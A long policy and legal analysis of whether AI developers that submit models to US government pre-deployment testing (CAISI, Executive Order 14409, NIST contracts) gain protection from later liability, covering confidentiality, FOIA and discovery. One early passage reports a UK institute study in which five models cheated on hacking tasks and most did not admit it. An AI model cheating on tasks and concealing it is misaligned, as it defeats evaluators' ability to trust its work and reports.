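# Does cooperating in government testing of AI models protect developers later?

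## How governments test AI models, and what protection could mean

In pre-deployment testing, a government body evaluates an AI model before its developer, the company that trained it, releases it. Developers in the United States and the United Kingdom mostly take part by choice. They give officials access to the unreleased model, often in a more dangerous form than customers will get, and the officials try to find out what harm someone could do with it. A developer may hope that cooperating will protect it if a regulator, a prosecutor or an injured person later takes action against it, but the testing may equally give them evidence. Judging which is more likely requires knowing who does the testing, what they learn, and what "protection" means, because the word covers at least five different things.

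### The testing bodies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does most American government testing of AI models. It is a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though NIST still uses the older initials in its own list of news. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office's job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on hacking, biology and chemical weapons. Besides testing American developers' models, it is supposed to guard American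 technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the US center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. Officials at the center have begun to answer informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would come under the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director.

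The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that, in one study, the institute gave five leading models a series of hacking tasks and watched for cheating. All five cheated, and most did not acknowledge it when asked. The British and American bodies have cooperated since their early days and have run at least one joint exercise.

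Since June 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, has had a part as well. Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary federal review of models with advanced hacking ability. The NSA's director decides, by a classified benchmark, how able a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The law firm Ropes & Gray drew attention to this in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), noting that the final word belongs to an intelligence agency and not to a civilian regulatory body like NIST. (That flatters NIST a little, since it writes standards and does not regulate.)

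### From pledges to agreements

In 2023, leading developers made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. That October, President Biden signed an order on AI safety, and the Commerce Department then set up the AI Safety Institute. Formal agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI followed on August 29, 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each as a memorandum of understanding giving the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to work closely with its British partner to suggest safety improvements to the developers.

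President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025, but the institute kept operating. It got its new name that year and was expected to shift its focus from safety to speeding up AI. It still continued to test models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson told Axios that its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda.

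The June order followed within a month. Later in June, Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reported that the White House was urging Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did. Officials finished the framework for the new review at the start of August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only the companies taking part would see the details. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said that observers expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way.

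People disagree about how voluntary this process still is. The order itself rules out reading it as a licensing requirement. But Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a "de facto" licensing system, and pointed out that outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. Because the public cannot read the framework, Conner's label is a judgement about how the process works in practice more than about its text. A company that takes part because it is afraid to refuse has less claim to credit for cooperating than one that volunteers, but perhaps a stronger claim that it did what the government wanted.

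Other checks are developing alongside government testing. In September 2026, President Trump asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI companies agreed in December to hire external safety auditors by the end of that month. Unlike CAISI, those auditors would be private firms paid by the developers.

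### What happens in a test

A developer gives the evaluators access to a model, usually some time before launch. They give it tasks in an area of concern, such as finding a software flaw and writing a program to exploit it, and score how far it gets. They may do some of this work in classified settings. Then they tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides what to change. Testing can continue after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement of the May 2026 agreements, describes the purpose as sharing information, prompting "voluntary product improvements" and giving the government a clear view of what AI can do. None of these purposes includes certifying that a model is fit to release.

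In the same announcement, NIST says that developers frequently provide models with "reduced or removed safeguards". Safeguards are the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests and the filters that screen its inputs and outputs. They make it harder to measure what a model can do. If a model refuses to write an attack program, the evaluator learns that the refusal training works, but not whether the model could have written the program. That ability matters because users find wordings that get around safeguards, and a thief who copied the model could remove them altogether.

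Because of this practice, the most alarming results in the government's files will often come from a version of the model that no customer ever used. Such a result does not show that the released product would do the same for anyone who asked. The developer may have to persuade a jury of this, though an engineer would see it at once.

NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 5, 2026, including some of models that were still unreleased. That appears to be the latest public total, but it seems to include assessments made after release, so it doesn't show how many models developers submitted in advance. The total has since risen by at least one, because CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026. Outsiders will find it hard to keep count. The Associated Press reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its findings on how safely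 particular systems perform, and that Congress had begun asking why in August.

### Five meanings of protection

Suppose a developer gives CAISI a new model in March. The evaluators find that, with its safeguards off, the model can break into a type of server that many hospitals use. The developer strengthens the safeguards and releases the model in April. In June, a criminal gets around the safeguards and shuts down a hospital. The developer would now like its cooperation in the testing to help protect it.

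A developer would be best placed if a legislature had passed a safe harbor, a rule that a party who meets set conditions will not be penalised, or will be penalised less. The conditions might be that the developer submitted the model for testing and fixed what the evaluators found. The parties would then argue in court about whether it had met them. Where no such rule exists, a developer may still act as though one did, trusting officials to be lenient with a company that cooperated. This is an implied safe harbor, and a judge has no text to apply.

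A developer without a safe harbor could argue that it would be unfair for the government to treat the April release as wrongful, because the government saw the model in March, knew what it could do and raised no objection. This is a claim of regulatory reliance, which holds that the government must stand by what it earlier said or accepted because someone acted on it. The claim's weak point is that the developer must have something to rely on. A score on a hacking benchmark is not obviously an acceptance of anything, and silence after a test is even less of one. It is also unclear why the argument would work against the hospital, which made no statement to anybody.

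Use limits restrict the evidence that can be used against a developer, but they don't change its liability. Under such a rule, the March findings, given for the purpose of testing, could not be used in a case against the developer. Its opponents would need other evidence of what it knew. How much this protects the developer depends on whether such evidence exists. If the developer's own engineers had found the same weakness in February and written it down, a limit on CAISI's report alone would help it little.

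Another possible form of protection is leniency. Agencies have enforcement discretion, meaning they can decide whether to act on a violation. An official with a good case against a developer might drop it or seek a smaller fine because the company had been open. Governments can grant or withdraw this protection without passing a law, and the officials who remember the developer's cooperation may have left by the time it needs their help. A developer that had built a good relationship with CAISI's director in the spring of 2026 would have had to start again by the autumn.

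Finally, cooperation may make a developer look more legitimate. Customers, legislators, judges and jurors may think better of a company that let outsiders examine its product. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had something similar in mind when the institute changed its name in 2025. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him describing a place to ask "Is this a safe model?" and adding that "we're not going to regulate it". Legitimacy gives no legal immunity, but it may influence how people use their discretion. It also depends on people being able to learn the result, so a good report that the government keeps private will reassure very few of them.

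### How cooperation can expose a developer

The same test puts the developer in a worse position in some respects. For one thing, the company can no longer truthfully say, as it might have before March, that it had no idea its model could break into hospital servers. Much of the law of negligence and fraud depends on what a defendant knew or should have known. A developer that learned of a danger and released the model anyway is harder to defend than one that never found out, even if the second was more careless.

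Testing also leaves records, such as reports, messages, meeting notes, and lists of suggested fixes, including those the developer rejected. Large developers would have many damaging records even without government testing, because they test their own models. Government testing adds a second set of files that the developer does not control and cannot edit or delete.

The Congressional Research Service's briefing on the June order, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says that companies taking part may gain closer security collaboration with the government "but also potential exposure to more probing questions" about how they built and trained their models and what their internal attack tests found. It also warns that sensitive details gathered in federal systems could attract attackers.

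Refusing to take part in testing has drawbacks too. The White House's pressure on Meta shows that officials notice which developers don't participate, and a lawyer for the hospital would surely ask why a developer had refused. The fair comparison is between a developer that cooperated and one that declined, both facing the same lawsuit.

### The tester is rarely the enforcer

CAISI cannot fine anyone or take a developer to court, but in the hospital case many others could. The Justice Department prosecutes computer crime, and the Federal Trade Commission pursues companies that mislead consumers about their products. Other parts of the executive branch have their own powers; the Congressional Research Service notes that in 2026 the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking ability. State attorneys general bring cases under state law. The European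 Commission enforces the EU's AI Act against American developers that sell in the EU. The hospital and its patients can also sue without any official's permission.

This separation probably makes testing easier to arrange. A developer can be frank with an office that has no power to punish it, and might well refuse to give a model without safeguards to an office that did. But the separation also makes any gratitude the developer earns less useful, because a CAISI official who thinks well of a company has no say over what a prosecutor in California or a regulator in Brussels does.

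Even if the agency that tests a model has no enforcement powers, its findings may reach officials at agencies that do. NIST says evaluators from across the government may take part in CAISI's tests and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. Under the June order, the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security share the work of designing the review. Whether officials may act on a finding depends on rules separate from the test.

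Congress may yet link testing to enforcement. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would only write the existing center into law, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three more recent proposals that go much further, creating a regulator in the Commerce Department and giving the government power to block dangerous models. Two of them, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would leave the testing to independent organisations. The third, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary stop a release, so anything a developer disclosed to the evaluators would go straight to the department deciding its case. None of the three would displace stronger state laws, so a developer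 that satisfied the new federal regulator could still face a state attorney general who took no part in the testing.

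## What the testing agreements promise and disclaim

None of those bills is law yet. For now, the US government tests AI models under CAISI's agreements with individual developers, President Trump's June 2026 order, and the framework officials wrote to carry out that order. Only the order is public, so outsiders have to infer the other terms from press releases, news reports, and contracts that NIST uses for similar work.

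### The agreements between CAISI and developers

NIST has announced its testing agreements from 2024 and 2026 but has not published the text of any of them. It called the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda of understanding, which are documents that record what two parties intend to do. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described them as not legally binding. Memoranda of understanding usually are not, although they can contain some binding clauses, for instance on confidentiality.

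In the 2024 announcement, NIST offered developers joint research and suggestions for safety improvements in return for access to their models. It did not commit to making those suggestions before a launch or to telling a company when it had done enough. It also did not mention any benefit for a company that followed the advice.

NIST announced in May 2026 that the parties had renegotiated the 2024 terms to reflect the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan, the administration's 2025 policy document. A developer that signed in August 2024 was therefore renegotiating in under two years, with a government that wanted something different from the arrangement. That matters more to a lawyer who hopes to cite the agreement in 2030 than to an engineer who wants a second opinion on a model.

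According to the May announcement, the Commerce Secretary had made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" on testing and related research. The announcement gave CAISI no authority to speak for the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission, so a developer on good terms with CAISI is not necessarily on good terms with the rest of the government, though the phrase could suggest otherwise. NIST also wrote that the agreements were flexible enough to keep up with fast changes in AI. That flexibility helps with testing but makes it harder for developers to know in advance where they stand.

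The government removed the announcement from its website within a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that visitors the following Monday found an error message, and that the link later led to CAISI's general website. The deletion does not cancel the agreements, and copies of the announcement survive, but the announcement was the only official account of what the companies had agreed to.

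### NIST's habits as a contract writer

NIST does publish some of its other contracts with companies, which suggest what terms its lawyers usually insist on. One is the agreement for the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a research group since renamed the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. Any organisation that can contribute expertise, products, data or models may apply, and NIST requires those it selects to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a standard contract between a federal laboratory and an outside party. NIST's *Announcement* shows that CAISI has also signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for secure computation. However, article 4.6 of the consortium's CRADA excludes testing models for national-security risks, which is what CAISI does with unreleased models, so we cannot assume that the testing agreements contain the same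 terms.

The other contract is NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement*. ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) is a NIST programme in which companies submit their own chatbots for evaluation. NIST checks that the chatbot works as its maker claims, has people try to make it misbehave, and then watches ordinary users talk to it. As in CAISI's work, companies give the government their own systems to test, but less is at stake in ARIA's three test scenarios, which are called TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Path Finder.

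Both contracts rule out a government endorsement of the company. Articles 2.2 and 7.4 of the CRADA do this for consortium members, and article 7.5 sets out what members may say publicly about taking part. In the ARIA agreement, the company promises "not to claim, infer, or imply Governmental endorsement" of its chatbot or of any resulting product. It also accepts that NIST is not testing for "operational, oversight, reporting, or certification purposes", a disclaimer that appears three times in the six-page agreement.

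NIST disclaims "oversight", which can reassure a company that its chatbot is not being tested in order to police it. NIST also disclaims "certification", so the company cannot present the result as a pass. This suits NIST well enough, because a laboratory that neither polices nor approves anyone can stay out of arguments about whether a product should have been on the market.

On liability, the consortium's CRADA protects the government. NIST gives no warranty (article 7.3), and the member indemnifies the government (article 7.2), agreeing to cover losses from claims against the government that fall under the clause. The ARIA agreement has no such indemnity. It leaves claims about NIST's own conduct to existing federal statutes, chiefly the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the United States for some kinds of negligence by its employees. The government does not take on any share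 of what a company owes to people its product has harmed under either contract.

Either side can leave on 30 days' notice under both article 6.2 of the CRADA and the ARIA agreement. A company that quits ARIA can make NIST stop using its chatbot, but NIST keeps the answers the chatbot has already given. If CAISI's agreements work the same way, a developer could not erase a bad result by withdrawing.

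Under both contracts, informal assurances also have almost no force as contract terms. Article 7.1 of the CRADA is an "entire agreement" clause, standard wording under which the written contract replaces anything the parties told each other beforehand. The ARIA agreement can change only through a document signed by authorised representatives of both sides. If a CAISI evaluator tells a developer's engineers on a call that the model looks fine to ship, the engineers may well repeat the remark in court. But if the testing agreement has a similar clause, as it probably does, the remark does not change anyone's obligations.

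Under the ARIA agreement, NIST may use the company's software and access credentials only for the research project, and must delete them within 60 days of the project's end, apart from one copy kept to prove that it followed the rules. This limit does not cover what NIST finds out. The conversation logs, the assessors' judgements and the scores count as results, which NIST may publish at its discretion after contractors have removed details that identify the people involved. The company may announce which published answers came from its chatbot, so NIST apparently does not plan to name it. The limit would be little use to the developer in the hospital case, whose problem is the finding that its model could break into the servers.

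The ARIA terms also leave whistleblower law unchanged, as any agreement with a federal agency probably would. If a NIST employee has evidence of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", which would seem to include a model that can shut down hospitals, the employee can still take it to an inspector general. NIST employees can also still talk to Congress.

NIST lists only two benefits for the company under the heading "Benefit to Provider". The company has its chatbot assessed in an impartial setting, and it helps to design better evaluations.

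### The terms of the June 2026 order

Executive Order 14409 is a better source for the newer review of models with advanced hacking ability, because its full text is public. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to build two things, the first of which was the classified benchmark for covered frontier models. Under the text in the Federal Register, officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". A developer may therefore learn that its model exceeded the threshold without learning what the threshold is or by how much the model exceeded it. The benchmark would be an awkward basis for a safe harbor, because developers may not be allowed to know the conditions they have to meet.

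The second was a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners". These organisations receive the model early so they can use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

In the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to the other trusted partners, although press reports often describe them as a period before public release, as Forlini (2026) does in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. If those partners then work with the model for some weeks, the government will have had it for well over a month by the time the public gets it. In a later dispute, the developer could argue that officials knew about the danger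 for that long and raised no objection, and its opponents could reply that the developer had just as long to do something about it.

The companies bargained over this period. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, compares the signed order with a draft from May. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14. The only other notable change, according to BGR, added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials consulted. The companies did not get protection from lawsuits in return for access, whether or not any of them asked for it.

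The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The requirement on "use" matters most to a developer worried about evidence, because it is the closest the order comes to limiting what agencies may do with a model or the findings from testing it. It could mean, for instance, that the NSA may run the model only to test it, or that no agency may use the findings in an enforcement case. The president left the choice to the people writing the framework.

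Section 3(c), which rules out mandatory licensing, also has a disadvantage for developers. Because the government does not issue licences, a developer that completes the whole review receives no document stating that the release was lawful.

The general provisions at the end of the order remove most of any protection that might be left. Section 5(a) preserves every power that agencies already had, including the power to investigate a company that took part. Section 5(c) states that the order creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce against the government, its officials "or any other person". The developer therefore could not use the order as a source of legal rights against the hospital, and the hospital could not sue a developer under the order for skipping the review. Nearly every executive order ends with a paragraph like this, so it doesn't show any particular hostility to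 AI developers.

Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. In the hospital case, it most obviously applies to the criminal, not the developer. But it has no exception for companies that submitted their models, and it mentions people who use AI agents to access data unlawfully.

The order neither rewards developers for taking part nor penalizes them for staying out. Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, think taking part may be close to compulsory anyway, but the order gives no legal credit to developers who join because of that pressure.

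### The unpublished framework

If any document offers developers a better bargain than the order does, it is the framework. The order set a deadline of August 1, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted a White House official who said that officials had met it. The article also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials went through the text with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini called the text a draft and said it was unclear whether it was final.

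A lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act has since produced a description of the document, but not the document itself. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's index of the records it is withholding, which includes a seven-page Word file titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated July 31, 2026. That date supports the official who said the work was done on time, although officials could have revised the file after the August meeting. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported that the government refused to hand over the key documents.

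The framework is only seven pages long, and NIST used six pages just to arrange the testing of meal-planning chatbots. The framework has to cover the designation of models, access to them, the choice of partners, and all the requirements from confidentiality to use. It may do this in general terms and leave the details to a separate agreement with each company, in which case even the framework would not settle what protection a particular developer has.

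The plaintiff, the advocacy group Protect Democracy Project, had asked for records identifying the legal authority for the framework. In the index, the government cited a draft of an executive order from May 24, which suggests that the framework rests more on the president's own instructions than on any new grant of power from Congress. A president can tell federal agencies to treat cooperating companies leniently, but he can't use a private understanding with those companies to take away a hospital's right to sue under state law.

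Most of the other withheld records are 28 emails and letters, dated from June 25 to September 17, in which the government told AI companies which trusted partners it had cleared to receive a covered model before its release. The first is five weeks older than the framework file, so officials were already clearing partners while they were still writing the rules. These messages are the closest thing to a permit in the system. If the government later complained that a developer had given a model to a cleared partner, the developer would have a good answer in writing. But the clearances covered recipients, and there is no sign in the index that the government declared any model safe for everyone else.

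Some developers may not be able to take part with all of their models. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that the framework covers only closed models. Presidential advisers told the August meeting that for now they would not start voluntary testing of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A company that releases such a model has no review to cite later, even if it was willing to be tested. The article also reported that the White House had put no single department or official in charge, and that the National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary were leading the work together. A developer seeking a promise of leniency would first have to find out which of them could give it.

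The voluntary safety pact of September 2026 is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and strong internal controls. The companies make the promises in that plan. A "morally binding" commitment is an unusual thing to rely on in court, although a plaintiff might read it to a jury if the company had broken it.

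### What the hospital's opponent could use

Even if the developer in the hospital case had signed every agreement on offer, the order would give it no safe harbor, and the contracts that NIST has published place the risk on the developer. To claim regulatory reliance, the developer would need a statement by the government that the April release was acceptable. The clearances for trusted partners are the best candidates, but they would not help if the criminal was an ordinary customer.

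The most plausible protection in these agreements is a limit on how information may be used. The order calls for some rule on use, and NIST has accepted one in ARIA, so the framework or the developer's own agreement with CAISI may well include one. Only the government and the companies have seen the wording that would determine whether such a clause covers test results and whether it binds prosecutors as well as testers. Even a strong clause would bind only the parties to the agreement, so it would not bind the hospital.

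Section 5(a) of the order does not change agencies' discretion to show leniency, so the lawyer can only ask for it.

The developer can still try to look responsible by telling the jury that it gave the government its model before release, a fact that NIST itself may have announced. But if its agreement resembles the ARIA contract, it cannot claim that the government approved the model.

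## Who can see and use what the tests find

By the end of March in the hospital case, CAISI and the developer both know that the model can break into the servers, and both probably have a written record of this. The law protects CAISI's copy fairly well from the public but much less from other officials, and it gives the developer's copy almost no protection from anyone who sues.

### What NIST agrees to keep secret

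CAISI's confidentiality terms with developers are unpublished. The nearest guide is Article 4 of the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) for NIST's AI consortium, though that contract excludes national-security testing. The article defines proprietary information and commits the parties to "best efforts" to keep it confidential. It still lets the federal government share that information internally and makes an exception for disclosures required by law.

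Contracts of this kind usually define proprietary information as trade secrets and confidential business information that a company hands over and marks as such. The developer's model and its internal test reports would fit this definition if they were marked. The March finding fits less well, because CAISI's staff produced it. "Best efforts" is only a promise to try, so NIST could keep it and still lose the file to a hacker. A court order to produce a document would also override the contract.

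Federal law adds something to the contract. Under the statute on CRADAs, section 3710a of title 15 (U.S. Code's *Cooperative research and development agreements*), officials may not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information that they obtain from a company through such an agreement. The rule for information that comes out of the joint research is softer. The laboratory's director "may provide appropriate protections" for up to five years, including an exemption from FOIA, if the information would have counted as confidential coming from the company. So the developer has firm protection for what it gave CAISI, but for what CAISI found it depends on a director's choice. (CAISI has had several directors this year.)

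An agency can extend the five years to as many as 30 if the information needs longer to reach commercialization, as nuclear technology might. It would be hard to justify an extension on that ground for a finding about how to break into hospitals.

It is also unclear whether the statute covers CAISI's testing agreements, since NIST called the 2024 ones memoranda of understanding. But Congress defined a CRADA as an agreement in which a federal laboratory contributes staff, services or facilities, a company contributes resources of its own, and the two pursue specified research. Testing an unreleased model arguably fits that definition, whatever the parties call the document. A cautious developer would want the agreement to specify whether the statute applies.

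CAISI could also avoid some of the problem by holding less information. ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* describes the plan to use PySyft, software that lets researchers analyse private data without seeing or copying it. This could keep a developer's secrets out of government files, but the files would still include the test results, because CAISI wants those.

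### What the public can get under FOIA

If a journalist asked NIST for the March report, NIST would probably cite FOIA's Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from a person. The federal appeals court in Washington gave companies that cooperate voluntarily strong protection under this exemption in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). An institute that the nuclear industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident had given the Nuclear Regulatory Commission copies of its safety reports on power plants, on the understanding that the commission would not release them without the institute's consent. When an advocacy group asked for the reports, the court held that voluntarily given information is confidential if its owner would not customarily release it to the public.

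Information that companies had to provide got less protection than information they volunteered until the Supreme Court's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each shop took in food stamps. The lower courts ordered the department to release the figures because the retailers had not shown that publication would cause "substantial competitive harm". The Supreme Court threw out that requirement 6–3. Information is now protected at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The majority left open whether the assurance is necessary.

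A confidentiality clause gives a developer its assurance, so the open question matters mainly for what its engineers told CAISI informally. The developer would also keep this protection if Congress made testing compulsory, since the majority saw no good reason to read "confidential" differently for compelled information. But it has to actually keep the information private. Developers often summarise government tests in the safety documents they publish with a model, and they can hardly call those published results confidential.

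The bigger difficulty is the phrase "obtained from a person". Courts have generally read it to exclude information the government generated itself, but they have protected passages that would reveal what a company had supplied. CAISI's report on the hospital servers would contain both kinds of information, which is why the director's power to exempt research results under the CRADA statute matters so much.

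An exemption allows an agency to withhold a record but does not require it to. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential information when the disclosure is "not authorized by law", with penalties that include dismissal and up to a year in prison. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), however, the Supreme Court held that companies cannot sue under the Act. They can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information, but they need money and some advance warning to do so. In the food-stamp case, the department lost at trial and decided not to appeal. It alerted the retailers, and their trade association had to take the case to the Supreme Court without the department.

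### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

The lawsuit over the White House framework gives some idea of how hard the government would resist such a request. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026), sent to four agencies on August 7, asked for the framework and the names of the companies taking part. *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026), a statement by a lawyer at the organisation, reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director cited limited resources. The White House science office replied that it could not accept requests as attachments and asked the group to paste the text into an email. The Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had not acknowledged the request by September 1.

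Protect Democracy sued that day in the federal district court in Washington and asked for an order to speed up processing. The group says in its *Complaint* (2026) that it is not seeking classified information, including the benchmark and the threshold for covered models. It did not sue NIST or ask for test results, so the case concerns the rules of the review and will not directly decide who can see a finding.

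On September 15 the two sides agreed on a narrower request, which no longer included the names of the participating developers. The government still withheld everything. According to Bot Mutiny, the government said in an October 30 letter that it could not release even part of any record. It cited national security, confidential business information, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, and the exemption that covers presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice. As of November 6 there was no sign of a court ruling on any of these grounds.

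The national-security ground for withholding the framework looks odd, because FOIA's Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified material. In August, a White House official had told Axios that the administration did not have to broadcast something to everyone just because it was unclassified. Officials may have classified the framework later, or it may contain classified details. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a separate request. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), Hammond argued that the cyber director's office and the agencies carrying out the order cannot invoke executive privilege.

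The government is fighting hard to withhold a seven-page description of its own procedure, so a journalist has little chance of getting the March report. This secrecy helps a developer that wants to keep information from rivals and reporters.

### From the testers to the enforcers

The rules so far are about secrecy, but an enforcement agency doesn't need a finding to be public to use it. NIST could keep a report from the public while another part of the government built a case on it. Only a limit on how the government may use the findings would prevent this.

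Little in the published rules stops the government from sharing test findings among federal agencies. The consortium's CRADA allows sharing inside the federal government. The CRADA statute forbids disclosure but does not mention other agencies, so a developer could argue that sending its secrets to the Federal Trade Commission counts as disclosing them. The government could answer that the information never left the government. The Trade Secrets Act forbids only unauthorised disclosures, and an official who passes a file to another agency for official purposes can often find some authority for doing so.

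If NIST lets evaluators from other agencies into its tests, those agencies could learn of findings without NIST passing them on. CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, also both answer to the Commerce Secretary. The bureau issued the June 2026 directive that led to the suspension of two Anthropic models. CAISI's findings could reach the bureau without leaving the Commerce Department, though this doesn't mean that they prompted the directive.

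When NIST investigates why a building collapsed, federal law bars anyone from using any part of its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the collapse. Engineers can therefore write frankly about what went wrong. CAISI's reports on AI models have no equivalent protection, unless the unpublished framework contains one.

A clause that covers only CAISI's report would still let an agency read the report, learn where to look, and subpoena the developer's own documents. To protect the developer much, the clause would also have to cover evidence that officials found with the report's help, which is a lot to ask of a prosecutor.

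Some findings should be shared more widely. If the model broke in through an unknown flaw, someone has to tell the company that makes the servers. The June order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, since named GOLD EAGLE, in which the government works with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to confirm flaws and distribute patches. A warning sent through the clearinghouse could reach the hospital before the criminal attacks. It could also help the developer in court if the hospital received the patch but never installed it.

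State attorneys general and the European Commission would have more trouble getting CAISI's copy, but they can go to the developer instead. State attorneys general have subpoena powers, and the EU's AI Act lets the Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over information it needs to check compliance.

### The developer's copy

The hospital's lawyers would seek documents from the developer too. In discovery, the stage of an American civil case in which the parties exchange evidence, each side must hand over relevant documents it holds or controls unless a privilege covers them. A promise of confidentiality between CAISI and the developer is not a privilege. The judge may limit who can read the documents, but those limits often loosen once the case reaches trial.

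The hospital could also ask CAISI, but with less success, because Commerce Department rules forbid employees to testify or produce records in private lawsuits without the department's approval. The Supreme Court upheld a similar Justice Department rule in *Touhy v. Ragen* (1951). The Commerce Department rules make little difference if CAISI has already sent its findings to the developer.

Classified results are an exception, because the government can invoke the state-secrets privilege to keep evidence out of a case when its release would endanger national security. The Supreme Court explained in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) that the privilege belongs to the government and that a private party can neither claim nor waive it. The government might use it to stop the hospital from learning how the model scored on the NSA's benchmark, or to stop the developer from proving that the model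 scored well.

A developer might invoke the "self-critical analysis" privilege, which is meant to let organisations examine their own failings candidly. It goes back to *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal judge protected the minutes of meetings where a hospital's staff had reviewed their care of patients. Courts have since been reluctant to apply it. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court for the western states refused to extend it to a cruise line's routine safety reviews. The judges reasoned that companies have many other reasons to do such reviews, including avoiding lawsuits. Even a sympathetic judge would be unlikely to apply the privilege to CAISI's report, because the report is an outside body's assessment of the developer's work.

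Lawyers' advice has much better protection, but a developer that shares privileged advice with an outsider normally waives the privilege. Suppose the developer's lawyers write a memo on the legal risk of releasing a model that can attack servers, and the developer shows it to CAISI to be helpful. Under a doctrine called selective waiver, the developer could still withhold the memo from everyone else. A federal appeals court in St. Louis accepted this doctrine in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978), but nearly every other federal appeals court to consider it has rejected it.

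The courts' main reason is that the privilege exists so that people will speak frankly to their lawyers, and a company that shows the advice to officials is pursuing some other goal. They also think it unfair to let a company choose which of its opponents may see a document. Few courts have changed their view because of a confidentiality agreement. In the *Qwest* case (2006), a telephone company had given federal investigators more than 220,000 pages of protected material under written agreements, and the appeals court in Denver still made it give the pages to shareholders who were suing.

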